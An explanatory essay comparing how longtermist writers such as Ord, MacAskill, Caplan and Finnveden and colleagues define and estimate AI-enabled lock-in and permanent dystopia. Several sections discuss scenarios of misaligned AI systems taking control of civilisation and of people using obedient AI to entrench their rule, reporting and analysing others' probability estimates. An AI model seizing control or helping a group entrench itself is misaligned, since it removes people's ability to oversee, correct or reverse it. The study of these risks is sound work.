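# How longtermist writers estimated the risk of AI-enabled lock-in

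## What does an estimate of AI-enabled lock-in estimate?

AI-enabled lock-in is a hypothetical event in which people use advanced AI to fix civilisation's values or institutions for a very long time, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasts. Since 2020, several philosophers and researchers have argued that lock-in is possible and may happen this century. A few have estimated the probability of lock-in or of similar events.

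Most of these writers are longtermists, who think that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority today. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, starts from the stronger view that the effect of today's most important decisions on the long-term future matters more than anything else about them.

Longtermists care about lock-in because its effects might not fade. The effects of most actions do, and sceptics say that nearly all of them "wash out" over a long enough period. Extinction is the usual exception, since nobody remains to reverse it. If a regime or moral code could last as long as extinction does, influencing which one took hold would matter on a similar scale, so longtermists have reason to ask how probable lock-in is.

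The arguments begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) as AI that can do all tasks at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human. They mean roughly human-level AI, because they think their argument does not need superintelligence. Some forecasts of when such systems will arrive use a looser term, transformative AI, for AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

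The probabilities in this literature are credences, or degrees of belief, because there is no record of past global lock-ins from which to compute a frequency. A writer with a 10 percent credence in lock-in this century would regard odds of nine to one against it as fair.

Lock-in also overlaps with the older idea of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes by what becomes fixed: extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises his three types as undesired (wanted by none), enforced (wanted by some)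 and desired (wanted by most).

Ord uses "lock-in" broadly enough to include an asteroid that kills everyone, but his catastrophes include only bad outcomes. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that people might reasonably want to make some things true for a very long time, such as basic human rights. A probability of lock-in and a probability of existential catastrophe therefore each cover cases that the other leaves out.

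### What counts as lock-in

Ord defines lock-in as the point at which key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's entry on *Value lock-in* similarly defines value lock-in as the state in which nobody can still change the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth.

Finnveden and colleagues reject defining lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change, because that definition depends on who has the ability to make a change. An army of AI systems built never to want reform could have the weapons and skill to overthrow a regime tomorrow, but it never would. Whether that regime is almost impossible to change depends on whether the army's unused power counts as an option, and the definition doesn't specify whether it does.

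Jess Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) ties lock-in to a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If an AGI is the singleton and its values do not change over time, those values are locked in. This test is clear but strict. Two rival blocs that each kept their own values for a billion years would fail it, since neither is a singleton.

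*AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, moved to a definition based on uncertainty. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. In *global value lock-in*, the feature is the values of the powerful. Many sets of values might have prevailed beforehand, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The paper also counts lock-ins that end before civilisation does, if they last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to the value of the long-run future. Its example is a lock-in that ends when civilisation meets aliens after a billion years.

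Under this definition, a future that was bound to arrive anyway cannot become locked in, because there was no uncertainty to remove. The definition also covers both a tyrant's rash decree and the settled opinion of a society that has reflected for centuries and remains willing to change its mind, as long as change is equally unlikely in each case. Finnveden and colleagues concede that this is a drawback.

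Holden Karnofsky, whose series of essays argues that this may be the most important century in history, uses "lock-in" in a more everyday sense. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he uses it to mean that key things about society, such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. One of his scenarios shows how much this sense can differ from the uncertainty definition. Military competition among advanced societies never ends, and it fills the galaxy with whichever beings are the most aggressive and hardest-working. No government has fixed anything in place, and Karnofsky lists the scenario separately from lock-in. But the values of the powerful would have become predictable, which is close to what Finnveden and colleagues mean by global value lock-in.

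William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which introduced the subject to general readers, describes lock-in as a value system, or a set of them, taking hold and persisting for an extremely long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he calls the 2022 paper's definition the best he knows but notes that it is imprecise, because it does not specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant". On that definition, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. He therefore makes his central concept persistent path-dependence, meaning an effect that could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

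This covers cases that the idea of a locked-in state leaves out. Suppose that either the United States or China will become the dominant world power after superintelligence arrives. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, so that no particular state of society persists. But which country won could still make a lasting difference to how good the future is.

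Forethought kept using the older term. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published five months later, uses "lock-in" to mean civilisation entering a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or entering that state's basin of attraction (the range of conditions from which civilisation will drift into the state).

### One hegemon, several verdicts

Suppose that after AGI arrives, a ruler who does not age gains uncontested control of the world's armies and economy, and loyal AI systems make revolt hopeless. The ruler could still read a book of philosophy and decide to give power back to the people the next day.

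Whether a global dictatorship counts as lock-in depends on the definition. Under Ord's, the answer depends on whose options count, since the subjects can change nothing and the ruler can change everything. Under Riedel's, it is not lock-in, because the highest authority is a person whose values may change, not an AGI with stable ones. For Finnveden and colleagues, it depends on the ruler's character. If the ruler is very unlikely to adopt values outside a narrow range, global value lock-in has occurred. If the ruler is sincerely undecided and might end up anywhere, the values remain open, though who decides has become fixed. MacAskill treats a global dictatorship as clearly persistently path-dependent, even though the dictator might later cede power or reflect at length, because it makes entrenchment more likely and open moral debate less likely.

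An example with invented numbers shows how the estimate depends on the definition of lock-in. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that a world hegemon will arise by 2100, and ignores every other route to lock-in. Of those 30 points, she gives 10 to hegemons who irrevocably hand all authority to an AGI with fixed goals, 10 to hegemons who could change course but almost certainly never will, and 10 to hegemons whose eventual values nobody could guess. Her probability should be 10 percent for lock-in in Riedel's sense, 20 percent for global value lock-in, and 30 percent for persistent path-dependence. Under Ord's definition, it should be 10 or 30 percent, depending on whether the hegemon's options count.

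A forecaster can give three different probabilities of lock-in without contradicting herself if each is for a different event. If three writers each published one of those answers, they would seem to disagree by a factor of three, and the average of their figures would have no clear meaning. Two writers can also agree on a figure and mean different things by it. Before comparing any two estimates, one has to ask what would have to be true in 2100 for each writer to say that the event had occurred.

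### Could and would

Later authors rely most on *AGI and Lock-in*, whose main claims are about what would be feasible if AGI existed. The paper argues that people could store detailed specifications of values without losing information. With enough investment, they could also build institutions out of AGI systems that would, with high probability, pursue those values competently until something outside stopped them. Such an institution could last for at least millions of years, perhaps trillions, if the great bulk of the world's military and economic power backed its creation and armed it against outside threats.

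In "AGI and Lock-In", "technologically feasible" means that well-resourced actors who wanted stability could reasonably be expected to develop the technology. This is a stricter standard than logical or physical possibility. The paper does not claim that the technology would be ready as soon as AGI arrives, so AGI in 2095 might leave too little time for lock-in this century.

Likelihood is a further question. A rough way to connect the two is

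P(lock-in by 2100) = P(AGI in time) × P(stable institutions feasible in time, given AGI) × P(a sufficiently powerful actor builds one, given both).

In their 2022 paper, Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that the middle factor is high. A reader who accepts their whole case could still think lock-in improbable, because almost nobody might want to build an institution that its founders could not later redirect. Karnofsky likewise writes that a government able to achieve lock-in would not necessarily do so. The product is also a simplification. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that AI well short of human ability in some areas, or the right combination of other technologies, would be enough for extreme stability, and they think the world's values might settle by default, without a large effort by anyone.

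Finnveden and colleagues think there is at least a 20 percent chance that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, and, leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not. This is an estimate of what is possible, so it would be wrong to quote it as a 20 percent chance that lock-in will happen. It also doesn't set an upper limit on that chance, because it is a lower bound and concerns trillions of years, whereas they are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth.

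### People with AI, or AI without people

In the earlier example, the hegemon keeps control of the AI systems. Many discussions of AI risk concern the opposite case, where the systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and end up in charge.

Finnveden and colleagues introduce this second case when they discuss alignment. The institutions they describe need AI that reliably adopts the goals its builders choose, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. They suspect the problem can be solved with enough time and effort. If it is never solved and companies keep building more capable and numerous systems, they think the probable result is a world ruled by misaligned AI rather than a continuation of ordinary human politics. That outcome would rule out the human version of lock-in, but it would still meet the definition of global value lock-in if the misaligned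 systems held all power and kept their goals.

Someone who becomes more confident that researchers will solve alignment should therefore lower their probability of rule by misaligned AI, but may have to raise their probability that some group of people will use obedient AI to entrench itself. A single estimate covering both outcomes hides these opposite changes. Ord's figure for AI concerns the misaligned case, while MacAskill's statement that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century covers both cases and human extinction. He attributes most of the fall to events other than extinction and disempowerment by AI, and those other events include people using AI to entrench themselves. Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. For example, *Beyond Existential Risk* names a handover of control from humanity to AI, which might be voluntary, as a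 key moment of lock-in.

Even when authors mean the same event, some give numbers and others use words. Ord defends numbers in *The Precipice*. He writes that some people avoid them for fear of being pinned down, but "I'd love to be pinned down", because others can then find the mistakes. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in and gives no probability for it. To illustrate an argument, he supposes that lock-in, unfettered competition and an open future are equally likely, but one third is not his estimate of the risk.

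MacAskill's 2022 chapter also contains conditional claims. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a critical response, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the book's remark that if the world converged on one value system, there would be much less pressure on those values to change. The remark does not estimate how likely convergence is.

| Text | Year | Event it discusses | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
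| Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | Existential catastrophe, with unrecoverable dystopia as one form | Number, for existential catastrophe |
| Riedel, *Value lock-in notes* | 2021 | An AGI permanently fixing its own goals | Feasibility only |
| Karnofsky, *Weak point in “most important century”* | 2021 | Key features of society staying in place, plausibly for billions of years | Verbal: a "serious enough possibility" to raise the stakes |
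| MacAskill, *What We Owe the Future* | 2022 | A value system, or set of them, persisting for an extremely long time | Verbal, for lock-in |
| Finnveden and colleagues, *AGI and Lock-in* | 2022 | AGI-based institutions pursuing fixed goals for millions to trillions of years | Feasibility only, with a credence of at least 20% for trillions of years |
| Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence* | 2025 | Lasting, contingent effects on the expected value of the future | Number, for a fall in variance; verbal ("reasonably likely") for the events |
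| *Beyond Existential Risk* | 2026 | Entry into a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely to leave | Verbal: "reasonably likely" this century, and at least as likely as extinction |

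## What odds did earlier books give to a permanent dystopia?

The economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate appears in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) includes a table of odds for the main threats to humanity's future. The table covers permanent dystopia but does not list it separately.

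By "totalitarian" Caplan means a government that tries to remake human nature through terror, a single party and control of the economy. He excludes ordinary authoritarian rule, such as China's after Mao, and notes in a footnote that authoritarianism has historically been quite durable. His 5 percent estimate therefore leaves out a less ambitious autocracy that ruled the world for millennia, though such a regime could easily meet later definitions of lock-in.

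### Caplan's reasons

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. In a 2005 Econlib post previewing his chapter, Caplan wrote that if such regimes are inherently short-lived, totalitarianism probably doesn't belong in a book about global catastrophes. He admits that the evidence is thin, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it amounts to one data point. But he thinks most of it suggests that the regimes could have survived much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the system. Caplan rejects the idea that the system had become unworkable, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. On his account, the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing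 lives and wealth.

They were unwilling largely because senior officials, the people most likely to travel, found that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders from learning this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But a closed country cannot borrow ideas from abroad, so it falls behind, perhaps so far that foreign powers can remove its government at little risk.

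That dilemma disappears if no free country is left to see or fear. A totalitarian world state could stagnate for centuries without falling behind a rival. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian powers, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, though one of the powers might liberalise and make the others look bad.

New technology could solve the succession problem from inside the regime. Caplan expects better surveillance to help a totalitarian regime little, since the later Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater danger to such a regime comes from party members who hide their doubts and rise to the top. Brain scans or genetic tests might expose them, and drugs or genetic engineering might produce a population too docile to doubt. Life extension would remove the need for a successor.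 Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if it had kept them in peak condition.

### What his conditional odds imply

Caplan also says how his 5 percent would change if he learned certain facts about the future.

| What Caplan supposes | His probability of a lasting world totalitarian state |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
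| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Political unification affects Caplan's estimate far more than genetic screening does. Putting governments in charge of genetic screening roughly triples the risk, whereas moving from a world that keeps all its countries to one with a single country multiplies it by 250. Caplan gives no separate figures for brain scans or life extension, so the modest effect of genetic screening may not hold for technology in general. Consistent with these estimates, he warns that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could be used to justify a world government, which might then turn totalitarian with no free country left to act as a check on it.

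Caplan's figures also imply that the chance of a single world state is at most 20 percent. He puts the risk at 25 percent given one country and 5 percent overall, and 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Yet he writes elsewhere in the chapter that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" meant 60 percent, the overall risk would be at least 15 percent. He may have in mind a federation whose members still count as countries, as the members of the European Union do, but he doesn't say so.

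AI plays almost no part in the estimate. Caplan thinks that major moves towards world government will happen democratically or not at all, and that the danger lies in what the government later becomes. Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, had suggested that the first nation or bloc to achieve a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate everyone else. Caplan replies in a footnote that modern communications make it "highly implausible" that the first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough. A reader who thinks it could has a reason to go above 5 percent, but can't just adopt Caplan's 25 percent. He gave that figure on the assumption that a world state would begin as a democracy, and one founded by conquest would presumably be more dangerous.

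Caplan calls his 5 percent estimate a guess in the chapter, and in a 2008 Econlib post he told readers that if the chapter made them fear for their own future, they were taking him too seriously. That post is about personal danger over a lifetime, though, while the 5 percent covers a thousand years. Spread evenly, the estimate is about half a percent per century. Caplan would presumably put the first century's risk lower, because he considers world government improbable in the immediate future.

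Caplan put the risk of a totalitarian regime lasting at least a thousand years at 5 percent. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, thinks the risk is much lower, because most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. However, its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes Caplan's estimate as a risk of "perpetual totalitarianism". A regime that fell after 1,500 years would count for Caplan but not for 80,000 Hours, so the two may disagree less than they appear to.

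### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

Ord might not count that 1,500-year regime either. In *The Precipice*, a dystopia is an existential catastrophe if entering it closes off almost all of humanity's potential for a worthy future, even if escape is possible or it doesn't last millions of years. If, when the regime ends, civilisation is much more likely to go extinct or collapse than to recover, the catastrophe happened when the regime began. If humanity's chances are still intact, Ord calls the period a dark age, however long and cruel it was. Caplan's definition depends instead on how long the regime lasts.

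Of Ord's three kinds of unrecoverable dystopia, the *enforced* one, which some inhabitants impose on the rest, is closest to Caplan's. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord treats the regimes of Hitler and Stalin as a proof of principle, since each became an imperial superpower while keeping extreme control over its citizens. He thinks it unclear whether either dictator aimed to rule the whole world or had the means to build a lasting regime. AI could supply some of those means by allowing detailed, automated monitoring of everything that happens in public places, both physical and online. Ord also notes that the internet and encrypted messages help rebels, and he concludes only that there is a "credible chance" that the balance will shift towards control.

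Ord thus gives surveillance more weight than Caplan, who thought it would do little to lengthen a regime's life. They may disagree because they expect different things to bring a regime down. Ord is concerned in the passage with public dissent, which monitoring helps against, but in Caplan's history the public was never the main problem. Monitoring would matter to Caplan if it could identify a future Gorbachev inside the party.

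An *undesired* dystopia is a world that nobody wants and nobody can leave. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia attributes it to a conflict between individual and collective interest, in which each person does what is best for them given what others do, and everyone ends up worse off. In an example borrowed from the writer Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but no one can safely be the first to stop. A forecast of world dictatorship would not cover this kind of dystopia, which can exist without a dictator.

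A *desired* dystopia is one that most inhabitants approve of. The same entry uses Bostrom's scenario in which people hand over more and more activity to AI agents or digital copies of minds, until no conscious being is left. The civilisation might be brilliant and productive, and its members might insist that their lives were going well, but on many moral theories nobody would have a life that mattered.

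Including this third kind makes a probability depend on ethics as well as prediction. Two forecasters could agree on everything that will happen in the next thousand years and still disagree about whether it amounts to a dystopia. Most people would call it a triumph if everyone permanently lived as comfortably as the most comfortable people do today, but a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call it a dystopia because it would fall far short of what was achievable. Caplan's 5 percent avoids this problem because historians with different moral views could agree on whether a world totalitarian state had existed.

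### Where dystopia fits in Ord's table

Table 6.1 of *The Precipice* gives Ord's personal estimates of the chance that various threats will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Michael Aird discusses it in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 EA Forum post. The main rows are below, along with where AI-enabled lock-in could fit.

| Ord's row | Chance in the next 100 years | Could it include AI-enabled lock-in? |
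|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Yes, if AI systems take control; unclear if people use obedient AI |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Not directly |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | Possibly, since Ord leaves the contents open |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | Yes, dystopian scenarios belong here |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | Not directly |
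| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| All natural risks together | About 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Total | 1 in 6 | |

Ord puts dystopian scenarios in the "other anthropogenic risks" row, along with nanotechnology, alien life, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. He gives the five a combined chance of 1 in 50 and does not divide it among them. Aird points out that Ord must consider at least some of them far more dangerous than nuclear war or climate change, and guesses that dystopia and nanotechnology might be the ones. If so, dystopia could account for most of the 1 in 50 chance.

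The "unaligned AI" row is harder to interpret. Ord focuses on an AI system that seizes control of the future, which he considers the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions people gradually handing over power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI. Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 covers these cases. Ord might have included misuse in the figure, thought it negligible, or thought it substantial but left it without an estimate. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI could therefore belong in the AI row, in the 1 in 50 for other risks, or nowhere in the table.

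The "unforeseen" row adds another 1 in 30 for dangers Ord had not identified. Some of these might be new forms of dystopia, but he could hardly estimate what share.

For these reasons, no one can extract a lock-in estimate from the one-in-six total. In Ord's broad sense of "lock-in", the total is itself the estimate, but most of it might be extinction. If "lock-in" means people using AI to entrench their own rule, the table sets only a very loose limit. The figure could be anywhere from close to zero to about 15 percent, though reaching 15 percent would mean absurdly assigning all of the AI, "other" and "unforeseen" rows to that one scenario.

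Subtracting the other rows from the total doesn't help either. The rows add up to about 19 percent, while one in six is about 17 percent. Some difference is expected, since Ord rounds his figures and two threats could both strike in the same century. But the gap is slightly larger than the 2 percent Ord gives the row containing dystopia, so any remainder would be meaningless. The total also assumes that humanity will take significant steps to reduce the risks. Ord thinks the total would be about twice as high without them.

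### How Ord reached one in ten for AI

Ord's largest figure is the one he explains most simply. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), he divides it into two steps. He gives about a 50 percent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he gives humanity an 80 percent chance of coming through the transition still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20 percent chance of losing control in a bad way:

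0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

For the first step, he starts from what he calls the overall view of the expert community. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, he described a 2016 survey that asked more than three hundred leading machine-learning researchers when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave a 50 percent chance by 2061 and a 10 percent chance by 2025.

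Ord's first step is cautious compared with the survey. A group that gives human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061 must give it at least that chance by 2120, and would normally give it more because of the extra six decades of research. If Ord had used 75 percent for the century and kept his second step, his answer would have been 15 percent. But the survey is evidence of what researchers expected, and they had no past cases of human-level AI to learn from.

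No comparable survey supports the second step. Ord argues for it by comparing humans with other species. Humans control their own destiny, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, because of their mental abilities, including the ability to learn from one another and work together. If a system surpassed those abilities, people would need another way to stay in control. The obvious way is to give the system goals that match their own. Ord told Fitch that the researchers working on this had found it much harder than one might have thought, and that some of them were among the leading voices of concern.

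The argument is a good reason to take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't determine how likely it is. Someone could accept all of it and still put the chance of failure at 5 percent, if they expected companies to solve the problem before building anything dangerous, or at 60 percent, if they expected a race. With Ord's first step unchanged, those estimates would give 2.5 percent and 30 percent for the century. The 20 percent is Ord's own judgement, and most disagreement about his result is probably about that figure.

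The second step also makes the scope of the AI row hard to settle, because Ord asks whether "we" remain in charge of our future. If a small group used obedient AI to rule everyone else, humans would still be in control, but humanity as a whole would not. The 20 percent could include or exclude that outcome, depending on whom "we" refers to.

Ord warns that his figures are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That gives a range of about 3 to 30 percent for AI and about 0.7 to 6 percent for the "other" row, which includes dystopia. Aird thought even a factor of three sounded surprisingly precise for this subject. Ord also writes that someone who put the AI risk at 1 in 100 would not be so far from him, because it wouldn't take much evidence to move a person from one figure to the other, and either would make the risk a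 key global priority.

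## How did What We Owe the Future reason about this century?

In endnote 2.22 of *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill put the chance of value lock-in this century at more than 10 percent, and the chance of it happening at some point at more than 80 percent, assuming civilisation doesn't end first. He seldom gave precise probabilities for such scenarios in the chapters themselves. Unlike Ord, he estimated the probability of lock-in separately.

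MacAskill makes the historical and conceptual argument behind the estimate mostly in the book's fourth chapter. He thinks that people can still influence which values guide the world, that values tend to become difficult to change once one set is dominant, and that AGI could make the dominant set permanent. He compares society to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape while it is hot but not once it has cooled.

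### Why he thinks values are still open

People can influence which values prevail only if the outcome is not inevitable. MacAskill therefore devotes a chapter to the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might not have happened. The historian Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 because its economic interests had shifted. In his notes, MacAskill cites evidence against this. British colonies were producing 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and British consumers paid 48 percent more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery. If economics did not force abolition, a weaker campaign or a different Parliament might have left slavery in place.

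MacAskill also expresses this as a credence. He imagines rerunning history a hundred times and stopping each run at today's level of technology. He thinks it more likely than not that at least 1 percent of the world's people would be enslaved in between ten and ninety of the reruns. The range is so wide that the claim amounts to saying that neither widespread slavery nor its absence was nearly certain. The sugar figures support his account of why Britain acted when it did, but they are weaker evidence on whether someone else would have ended slavery a century later if Britain had not.

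MacAskill focuses on values partly because he found little else that stays fixed. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had looked for locked-in technologies and found almost no plausible cases. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which is supposedly worse than the rival Dvorak layout, but he said the claims of Dvorak's superiority came from Dvorak himself. Even a bad keyboard would not last for millions of years, because anyone who expected to type for that long would switch. Values are harder to correct because people judge a proposed change by the values they already hold, so a society that prizes obedience will see little benefit in becoming less obedient.

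### The Hundred Schools of Thought

MacAskill's main historical model is ancient China. From about the sixth century BC, as the authority of the Zhou kings weakened, thinkers developed competing doctrines in what became known as the Hundred Schools of Thought. There were far fewer than a hundred schools, they borrowed from one another, and arguably only the Confucians and the Mohists had students who systematically developed a doctrine. The Mohists taught impartial concern for everyone, sometimes translated as "universal love". Confucianism, according to A Happier World's video script based on the book, encouraged respect for parents and obedience to authority. The other main traditions were Daoism and Legalism, a later label for thinkers who favoured strict laws and a strong state.

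The state of Qin, which followed Legalist ideas, conquered its rivals in 221 BC, burned books and executed scholars. Its dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years. At first, the Han court that followed preferred a mixture of Daoist beliefs and Legalist policies, with Confucian ritual to make them respectable. According to one ancient history, a Confucian master who insulted a Daoist classic in front of the empress dowager was locked in a pigpen and made to fight a boar.

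Confucians gained power later and more gradually than the traditional story suggests. MacAskill follows the historian Liang Cai, who found that Emperor Wu, usually credited with making Confucianism the state doctrine, appointed only six Confucian officials in half a century. Twelve reached leading positions during Emperor Xuan's twenty-five-year reign. Confucianism eventually became the philosophy of government and public life and remained so for most of the next two thousand years, while Buddhism and Daoism survived in private religion.

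An observer in 250 BC would have had little reason to expect the Confucians to win, so the Chinese case supports MacAskill's claim that an open contest can have a lasting and unpredictable winner. But the Qin's attempt at lock-in failed. They had an army, a doctrine and a willingness to kill dissenters, and still lost control almost at once. Confucianism lasted far longer, but it lost its official position when the imperial system fell in the early twentieth century, so the case shows that values can last a very long time but doesn't show that they can last forever.

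MacAskill is careful about how much of this influence survives today. The World Values Survey, which covers beliefs in over a hundred countries, places China and South Korea in a distinct "Confucian" cluster. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive, because answers can shift sharply between rounds and the clusters are based on only a handful of the survey's questions. An earlier draft of the book also used "persistence studies", which try to measure how events centuries ago affect people now. After critics attacked the methods, he commissioned a review of key papers and cut the findings. His historical argument therefore rests on selected cases, without an estimate of how often dominant values survive.

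### What AGI would change

Rulers have always had to rely on people who die, change their minds or lose to rivals. MacAskill thinks AGI could remove these weaknesses because it might greatly speed up technological progress and because AI systems need not die.

MacAskill explained the first point in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Progress is limited by how much research humans can do. If AI did the research, thousands of years' worth of technological advance might happen within a lifetime, and a single company, a single country or the AI systems themselves might gain enormous power. In his notes, he adds that the economic models behind this idea depend on how easily AI can replace other inputs to production and on whether new ideas become harder to find. If some essential task can't be automated, it could hold back the rest of the economy.

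Second, software can be copied exactly and moved to new machines. Atari's 1977 version of Pong, for example, can still be played online. MacAskill thinks an AGI's goals could be preserved in a similar way. Someone who wanted their values to last could create AGI agents that shared their goals, specify the goals directly, or "upload" their own mind by running a copy of it on a computer. If one value system then came to dominate the world, no competitor would be left to dislodge it. He suggests that conquest may well be the most likely way for one value system to become dominant.

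According to What We Owe the Future, lock-in might result from the combined effects of many AI systems rather than one all-powerful machine, or from AI that still lacks some abilities, such as handling physical objects. MacAskill's 10 percent estimate also covers cases where no single value system wins, such as a permanent balance between two blocs with fixed values.

AGI can cause lock-in this century only if it arrives in time. The notes to the AI chapter give other people's forecasts of when it will arrive but not MacAskill's own. The most detailed is by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system by comparing AI with biological systems. One comparison uses all the computation that evolution performed in producing the human brain. Her best guess was a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about 2050, with the date moving to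 2040 under aggressive assumptions and 2090 under conservative ones. MacAskill also cites Tom Davidson's central estimate of an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and the survey of machine-learning researchers that Ord used, which 352 of the 1,634 people contacted answered.

### The credences in note 2.22

MacAskill gives the following probabilities in one long note.

| Event | MacAskill's credence |
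|---|---|
| Growth slows towards stagnation this century | 35% |
| Growth becomes faster than exponential this century | 30% |
| Growth continues at about 2–4 percent a year this century | 25% |
| A global catastrophe kills billions this century | 10% |
| Value lock-in at some point, if civilisation doesn't end first | Over 80% |
| Value lock-in this century | Over 10% |
| Misaligned AI takes control of civilisation this century | Around 3% |
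| Civilisation ends this century, apart from AI takeover | 0.1% to 1% |

The first four rows are alternatives that add up to 100 percent. The other rows cover separate questions and overlap with them. MacAskill warns that the numbers are extraordinarily uncertain, that some of the events are vague, and that he would probably disagree with several of the figures by the time the book came out.

The two lock-in figures are lower bounds. "Greater than 10 percent" this century fits an estimate of 12 percent or 50 percent, so subtracting 10 from 80 does not give the probability that lock-in will happen after 2100. The figures also include good lock-ins, so they can't be compared directly with Ord's or Caplan's.

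MacAskill doesn't say how he got from the argument to "greater than 10 percent". As a rough check, if lock-in this century could happen only in the 30 percent of futures with faster-than-exponential growth, his figure would imply lock-in in more than a third of them. That would be a strong claim about what people or AI systems would do with their power, but a weaker one if lock-in could also happen in other ways, such as through a world government formed during stagnation.

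It is also unclear whether the 10 percent includes takeover by misaligned AI. If every such takeover counted as lock-in, and the true figure were close to 10 percent, about 7 points would be left for lock-in by people. MacAskill says he is much more concerned about the lock-in of bad human values than about takeover by misaligned AI, but that is consistent with either reading.

A probability of this size matters so much to MacAskill because of how he values the future. He thinks the expected value of civilisation's survival is positive but less than 1 percent of the value of the best feasible future. If the best future scores 100, preventing extinction would preserve less than one point on average, while steering civilisation from its expected course to the best one would add more than 99. He therefore says that improving the future's trajectory has over a hundred times the potential upside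 of safeguarding its existence. Ord, by contrast, gives civilisation something like an even chance of coming close to the best possible future if it avoids major catastrophe over the next few centuries. A reader who shares Ord's view would have less reason to prioritise lock-in over extinction, even if they accepted every probability in the table.

### Is the AI figure too low?

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the book soon after publication, thought that MacAskill greatly underestimated AI and overestimated stagnation.

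| Question | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2100 | About 33%, as Lifland infers | About 80%, barring an earlier catastrophe |
| Takeover by misaligned AI this century | Around 3% | 35% |
| Stagnation this century | 35% | 5% |

Lifland inferred the 33 percent by assuming that almost all of the 30 percent for faster-than-exponential growth depended on transformative AI, then adding the 3 percent for AI takeover. This sum may count some futures twice, since a takeover could happen in a world whose economy was already growing very fast. If so, the total would be nearer 30 percent.

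MacAskill's growth figures in *What We Owe the Future* are hard to reconcile with a probability of AGI this century far above 30 percent, unless he expected AGI to arrive very late in the century or a catastrophe to intervene. This inference depends on his believing that AGI would accelerate growth, and he writes in a note that AGI would be enough to speed up growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A probability of around 30 percent is lower than the forecasts he cites would suggest, since even Cotra's conservative assumptions gave a 50 percent chance by 2090. He may have discounted her model heavily, but he doesn't say so in the note.

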